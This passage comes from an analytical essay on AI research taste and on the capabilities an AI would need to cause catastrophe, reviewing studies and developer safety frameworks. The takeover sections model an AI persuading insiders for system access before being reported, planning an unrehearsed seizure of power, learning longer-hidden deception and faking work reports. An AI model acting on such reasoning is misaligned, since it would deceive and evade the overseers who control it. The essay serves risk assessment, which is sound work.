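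If good researchers want different things, a model could learn one person's taste instead of an average. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, tried this with seven researchers in quantum algorithms. Each researcher made 25 choices between research directions. The system learned from 15 of them and was tested on the other 10. Researchers given the same two directions sometimes chose differently.

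The system first learned a general pattern of preferences and then adjusted it for each person. On 70 test choices, it scored 0.693 out of 1, compared with 0.680 before any personal adjustment, a gain of only about one correct answer.

The general pattern came from a training method in which a "teacher" model could see what happened after each proposal, such as later papers and citations, and used this to rewrite the instructions of a "student" model that saw only the proposal. With GPT-5.5, the student's accuracy at choosing between two proposals rose from 66.7 to 83.3 per cent. But a panel of language models with the same hindsight chose the correct answers for that test, so the student may have learned what those models rate highly.

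Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected more data for *TIGER*. Two PhD researchers each rated 2,000 ideas, and the team trained a reward model on each person's ratings. The first researcher's reward model predicted that researcher's preferences 76.6 per cent of the time, and the second researcher's model predicted the first researcher's preferences 74.7 per cent of the time. Reward models trained on the ratings of three language models did so only 54 to 67 per cent of the time. The two researchers therefore had a good deal of taste in common that the language models did not share.

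Gu and colleagues then trained small models to propose ideas that each researcher would like. One researcher preferred these ideas to GPT-4.1's in 19 of 30 comparisons, and the other did in 17 of 30. The combined result, 36 of 60, could easily be chance, and GPT-4.1 is much older than today's best models.

The full system also penalised ideas that were unoriginal, impractical or dishonest about earlier work. In their most informative test, Gu and colleagues removed these penalties and trained a model only to score well on their imitation of one rater, the language model GPT-5.6 Terra. The real Terra then rated the full system's ideas higher in 69 of 76 comparisons. A model can thus score well on an imitation of a judge while producing ideas that the judge itself rates poorly.

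### Choosing the next experiment

Tactical taste is easier to test because the outcome arrives within hours. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) looked at 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken an unhelpful detour while working with Claude. Models were given the work up to that point and suggested a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than the researcher's actual next step. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 per cent of the time and, a few months later, Claude Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time.

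These figures don't show that the models had better judgement than the researchers, because Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher went wrong. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If Mythos Preview won 64 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second, it would beat researchers overall only if they went wrong in more than 68 per cent of moments. This somewhat understates the model's judgement, since it can't win by suggesting the same good step as the researcher. The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent is better evidence, since every model faced the same moments.

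AI can already choose experiments very well when it has a clear score to aim at. Anthropic gave a team of agents an open problem about whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents, which designed all their own experiments, closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

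Models can also learn to predict research results. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of competing ideas from published papers and recorded which idea in each pair had done better on benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on about 6,000 pairs and let it search earlier papers. On ideas about language processing, it picked the winner 64.4 per cent of the time, compared with 48.9 per cent for human experts. It reached 77 per cent on the full test set and 63.6 per cent on unpublished ideas. OpenAI's o3, without this training, did no better than guessing.

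In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo and colleagues (2024) asked models and experts to tell a real abstract from a version with altered results. The models were right 81 per cent of the time and the experts 63 per cent. The models may have noticed slight oddities in the altered text, but that can't explain the results on competing ideas.

The work on competing ideas is the best evidence that AI can overtake experts at one part of research taste, predicting which of two methods will score higher on a benchmark. People do this badly because they see the outcomes of few experiments, and the model did better after training on thousands. The skill is narrow, though, because it doesn't require knowing whether the benchmark measures anything important.

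### Ideas that someone carried out

Two studies by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto show most clearly the risk of judging ideas from written proposals. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human experts wrote proposals for research on language models, and reviewers rated the AI's ideas as more novel. The model was worse at evaluating proposals than at writing them, according to the news summary *When LLMs Propose Research Ideas*.

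In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Yang and Hashimoto randomly assigned AI and human ideas to 43 researchers. Each spent more than 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper about it. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. Scores for the AI's ideas fell significantly more than scores for human ideas on every measure, including novelty and excitement. The AI's ideas lost their early lead, and on many measures the human ideas moved ahead.

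A proposal can sound original because it ignores a practical difficulty that people discover only when they try the idea. Training on the reviewers' first scores would have rewarded ideas that seemed better than they were. The model is from 2024, so the size of the gap may have changed, but the problem with scoring ideas before anyone has tried them applies equally to Scientific Thinker and to the models that Gu and colleagues trained.

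Training on executed ideas would fix this, but executing them would take a lot of work. At 100 hours each, 6,000 projects would take 600,000 hours, or about 300 years of one person's full-time work. Wen, Si and colleagues avoided this by using published papers, where someone had already done the work. But researchers seldom publish their failures, so models trained this way see too few ideas that failed.

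### Solving problems and choosing them

Quick checks make a big difference in mathematics, where AI now settles famous open problems and a computer can often verify the proof. In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, usually with a single prompt for each.

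Mathematicians had already decided that these problems were worth solving, in some cases over many decades, by noticing which questions kept coming up and how much else depended on the answers. The model did not have to make that judgment. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but it would accept a correct proof of a trivial theorem too.

A hard proof requires tactical taste, because the prover has to choose which intermediate results to aim for. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz as saying that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture contains a completely new construction. AI can therefore have original ideas when a proof checker can eventually confirm that they worked. Developers might also train AI to choose problems by rewarding it for each conjecture according to how many later proofs the conjecture shortens. That count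 would also be a proxy, and a system might raise it by flooding the field with minor results that its own proofs then used.

### More ideas than anyone can test

Outside mathematics, scientists often need a laboratory to test whether an idea is right. In *AI in Science: Early Insights*, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41 per cent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 per cent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

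A growing backlog makes even modest taste valuable. Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve and a laboratory can test only the best-looking tenth. If its judge picks the better of two random ideas with probability a, the judge's ratings have a correlation of

sin(π × (a − 0.5))

with true quality. A judge who is right 60 per cent of the time would select ideas that are on average 0.54 standard deviations better than a random choice. At 77 per cent, the gain would be 1.32 standard deviations. These are gains from choosing well within one batch of ideas, and how far they would speed up AI research is a separate question.

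The backlog also makes taste harder to learn, because scientists see results for a smaller share of the ideas they consider. Like the personnel manager who hired only high scorers, scientists who test only the ideas an AI rated highly will never find out which good ones it rejected. A laboratory could correct this by reserving some experiments for ideas chosen at random, including ones that both the AI and the scientists rated poorly. That would be easy in machine learning, where agents can run many small experiments overnight, but very hard in medicine, where a single trial can take years.

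## How large an advantage would be dangerous

An AI could become dangerous before it became superhuman, and some superhuman AIs, such as the Stratego program Ataraxos, are not dangerous. The skill an AI would need to cause a catastrophe depends on how many attempts it gets and who is trying to stop it.

### Small effects on many people

In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI shifted opinions about one and a half times as far as elite debaters did. If a campaign hired 100 of those debaters for 100 days and each had 20 conversations a day, they would have 200,000 conversations in total. An AI that talked once to each of 50 million people would have 250 times as many, so its total effect would be nearly 400 times as large. Almost all of this advantage comes from scale, so even an AI half as persuasive as the debaters would have 125 times their total effect.

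A large total effect may still not decide anything. For an election,

votes switched = people reached × share who discuss the election × share of those who switch

Suppose the AI reaches 50 million voters, a tenth of them discuss the election with it, and 1 in 100 of those switches sides as a result. Those 50,000 switches move the margin by 100,000 votes, because each one takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other. If 100 million people vote, that is 0.1 percentage points, which would matter only in a very close race.

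Opponents can use AI too. If a rival's AI talks to the same 5 million people and gets 0.8 per cent of them to switch the other way, the net effect falls from 50,000 votes to 10,000. A small lead over the rival's AI then matters more than a large lead over human persuaders. People also become harder to fool once they have heard about a trick, whereas a software flaw can be exploited in every copy until someone fixes it. Some people will refuse to discuss politics with a machine.

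These replies are strongest for public campaigns, because a rival can't answer an argument it never hears. If most people got their political news from one company's assistant, they might not hear a rival's arguments at all in those conversations. The average effect can also hide the few people who matter most. If only one user in 10,000 would do something seriously harmful because a chatbot asked, an AI with 50 million users would have 5,000 such users.

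The AI would still have to find those people without alarming the others. Suppose it asks the employees of a large company, one by one, for access to a computer system. Each agrees with probability p, and each who refuses reports the request with probability r. The chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is about

p ÷ (p + r × (1 − p))

If 0.5 per cent of the people an AI asks agree and 5 per cent of the rest report it, the AI has a 9 per cent chance of persuading someone before it is reported. An AI five times as persuasive would have a 34 per cent chance, and to reach 90 per cent it would have to persuade nearly a third of the people it asked. If nobody reported anything, the first AI would have a 92 per cent chance of success after asking 500 people. Asking more people can therefore make up for being less persuasive when failed attempts have no consequences, but much less when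 the AI has to stay hidden.

### An attempt that nobody can rehearse

Seizing power from people is an extreme case of scarce feedback. An AI could not practise it under real conditions, because a realistic rehearsal would look like an attempt. Unlike a founder whose company fails, the AI might not get a second chance, because developers who caught it trying to take control would probably shut it down and watch its successors more closely.

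A plan of this kind would need to be very reliable. For a plan with ten independent steps to have a 90 per cent chance of working, each step needs about a 99 per cent chance. To be reasonably confident that a step was that reliable, the AI would need to try it about 300 times without a failure. It could practise breaking into copies of a program 300 times, but it couldn't test 300 times how a government would respond to losing control of its communications.

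The AI might also overestimate its chances. The plan that looks best out of many is probably worse than it looks, as with the negotiating strategies in the faulty simulator. A cautious AI might therefore wait, though its developers could replace it with a newer model in the meantime.

However, a plan can be new even when its parts are familiar. Models already look for security flaws, write persuasive messages, manage money and direct other agents in their ordinary work, and they get feedback on all of it. The engineers behind the Moon landings also practised most of the parts separately, but they then practised them together. Two months before the first landing, the crew of Apollo 10 rehearsed almost everything except touching down. An AI hiding its intentions would have to combine the parts for the first time in the real attempt, and unexpected interactions between them could ruin the plan.

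People have seized power without having done it before. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and an AI might also be able to wait for a crisis. But far more revolutionaries have failed than succeeded.

Defenders can rehearse more easily. They can give a model a chance to sabotage its work in a sealed test environment, see whether their monitoring catches it, and repeat this hundreds of times. The results are less informative if the model recognises the test, and they apply mainly to the kinds of sabotage the defenders thought of.

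Developers could also accidentally give an AI some of the missing practice. If they punish a system for faking user reports but discover the fakes only after several weeks, it may learn to fake reports in ways that stay hidden for longer. Repeated corrections like this could teach the long-term deception that ordinary training doesn't teach.

### Research taste and the speed of AI progress

Research taste is a less direct danger. An AI that chose better experiments could help its developers build more capable systems sooner, leaving them less time to find faults in each one.

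The forecasting group behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tries to estimate how large this effect would be. In the model,

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is how much experimental work a company can do with its programmers and computing power, and taste is how much progress it gets from that work. Once AI writes all the code, computing power limits the number of experiments, and better taste becomes the main way to get more progress from each one.

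The central parameter is the research taste of a researcher better than 99.9 per cent of the others, on a scale where the median researcher scores 1. It was originally set at 3.7. If a company replaced its whole staff with copies of an AI as good as that researcher, its research effort would be multiplied by about 3.4 with no extra computing power. (The multiple is below 3.7 because the staff's average taste is slightly above the median.) By mid-2026 the group's forecasters put the parameter between 4 and 4.35. Two of them had taken account of early results from an unpublished test, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on research-taste tasks with checkable answers.

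Better AI may have better taste, which in turn helps to produce still better AI. But progress also gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas. If each doubling of AI capability, measured by the computing power it would otherwise take, multiplies taste by 2ᵐ and the difficulty of further progress by 2^β, then with the same number of experiments

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(β − m)

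If β is 0.5 and m is 0.6, each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before, and ten doublings take 7.5 times as long as the first. If m is 0.4 instead, each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer than the one before, and ten take 14 times as long as the first. AI Futures Project calls the first case, in which progress accelerates, a "taste-only singularity". Its probability was 38 per cent under one forecaster's original settings.

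The main criticism is that nobody has measured these quantities well. AI Futures Project acknowledges that many of its parameter values are intuitive guesses, and the evidence on how much taste varies between researchers includes a survey of only 12 people. The model also extends the pattern of variation among human researchers far beyond the human range. If the pattern held, an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have about 45 times the median researcher's taste, before applying the model's upper limit. Nobody can check this figure against human data, because no researcher has ever been that far above the median. Taste may also go out of date as a field changes, in which case an AI would need a steady supply of new results to keep its taste current.

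However, fast progress may not depend on taste. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters instead of 33 and has no separate measure of taste. Its median forecast is still that AI will do more than 99 per cent of AI research and development in 2032, and in most simulations research output reaches 300 to 3,000 times its starting level by 2035. These parameters are mostly educated guesses too. But if they are roughly right, poor feedback on research taste would not prevent very fast progress, although superhuman taste could make it even faster.

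### What each threat would require

The main threats need different combinations of the four capabilities:

| Threat | Deception | Persuasion | Strategic planning | Research taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI swings a close election | Enough to hide who is behind it | Modest, but on millions of people | Little, since people can plan the campaign | None |
| AI talks an insider into giving it access | Enough to last until the insider acts | High if one report would end the attempt | Little | None |
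| AI seizes power in a single attempt | Very high, possibly for months | Enough to recruit or mislead key people | Very high, without a full rehearsal | None, unless the plan needs new technology |
| AI progress outpaces safety work | None | None | Enough to run long research projects | Helpful, but perhaps not essential |
| People gradually hand control to unreliable AI | Enough to make poor work look good | Little | None | None |

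The last threat requires the least skill. Models already produce reports of reviewing files they never opened, and if people trusted such reports in hospitals, banks and armies, serious faults could build up without any AI planning them. A sudden seizure of power requires the most skill. Among other things, an AI would have to deceive people for months while they checked its work and carry out a long plan in the real world better than skilled people can, and no AI has yet shown it can do either.

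### Where developers draw the line

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the capabilities that would require extra precautions. OpenAI's first framework tracked persuasion. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, a model would have reached the highest level if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interests. That ability is far beyond anything researchers have measured, and far more than an AI would need to swing a close election.

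In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the capabilities it tracks under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, and said it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. The framework also lists long-range autonomy and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) as subjects for further research, but sets no thresholds for them.

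Fortune (2025) reported that experts were divided about the new framework as a whole, though some praised its clearer risk categories. Mowshowitz agreed that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but thought OpenAI should still track it. He has a point, since only OpenAI can see how its models behave across millions of private conversations.

Persuasion partly returned in May 2026, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" among the serious risks but sets no levels for it, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than tests beforehand. It sets three levels for loss of control. A model reaches the middle one if it can work about as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and reliably evade several kinds of monitoring. OpenAI therefore treats deception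 as a serious risk before a model is superhuman, though it calls most of these levels exploratory.

The older framework remains in use but may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was on the way. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which on 1 September rated Astra as the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, still linked to the announcement of the 2025 version.

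Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction on persuasion. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), in September 2025 it added a level for models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations. Google DeepMind's current *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps this level but calls it exploratory. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, because the harm would develop fairly slowly and society could defend itself. Those reasons are more convincing for a public campaign than for an attempt to persuade one engineer.

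Google DeepMind has a deception level for models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that they would seriously undermine human control. It has no separate level for strategic planning or research taste. Taste matters only through its effect on AI research. The company recommends much stronger security for a model that could replace any of its AI research teams at similar cost, and a lower level applies once AI has substantially accelerated progress. Using these levels avoids having to measure taste, but by definition a model reaches the lower one only after the acceleration has begun, so the company has to rely on earlier warning signs.

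Google DeepMind (2026) tests for manipulation by randomly assigning people to material with no AI, an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, or an AI without such instructions, then measuring how their attitudes and behaviour change. These experiments can measure an average effect, but they would probably miss the rare people who would do something seriously harmful at an AI's request. If one person in 10,000 would, a study of 1,000 people has only about a 10 per cent chance of including at least one. A company is more likely to find these people by monitoring real conversations, as OpenAI prefers, but by then the AI may already have persuaded them.
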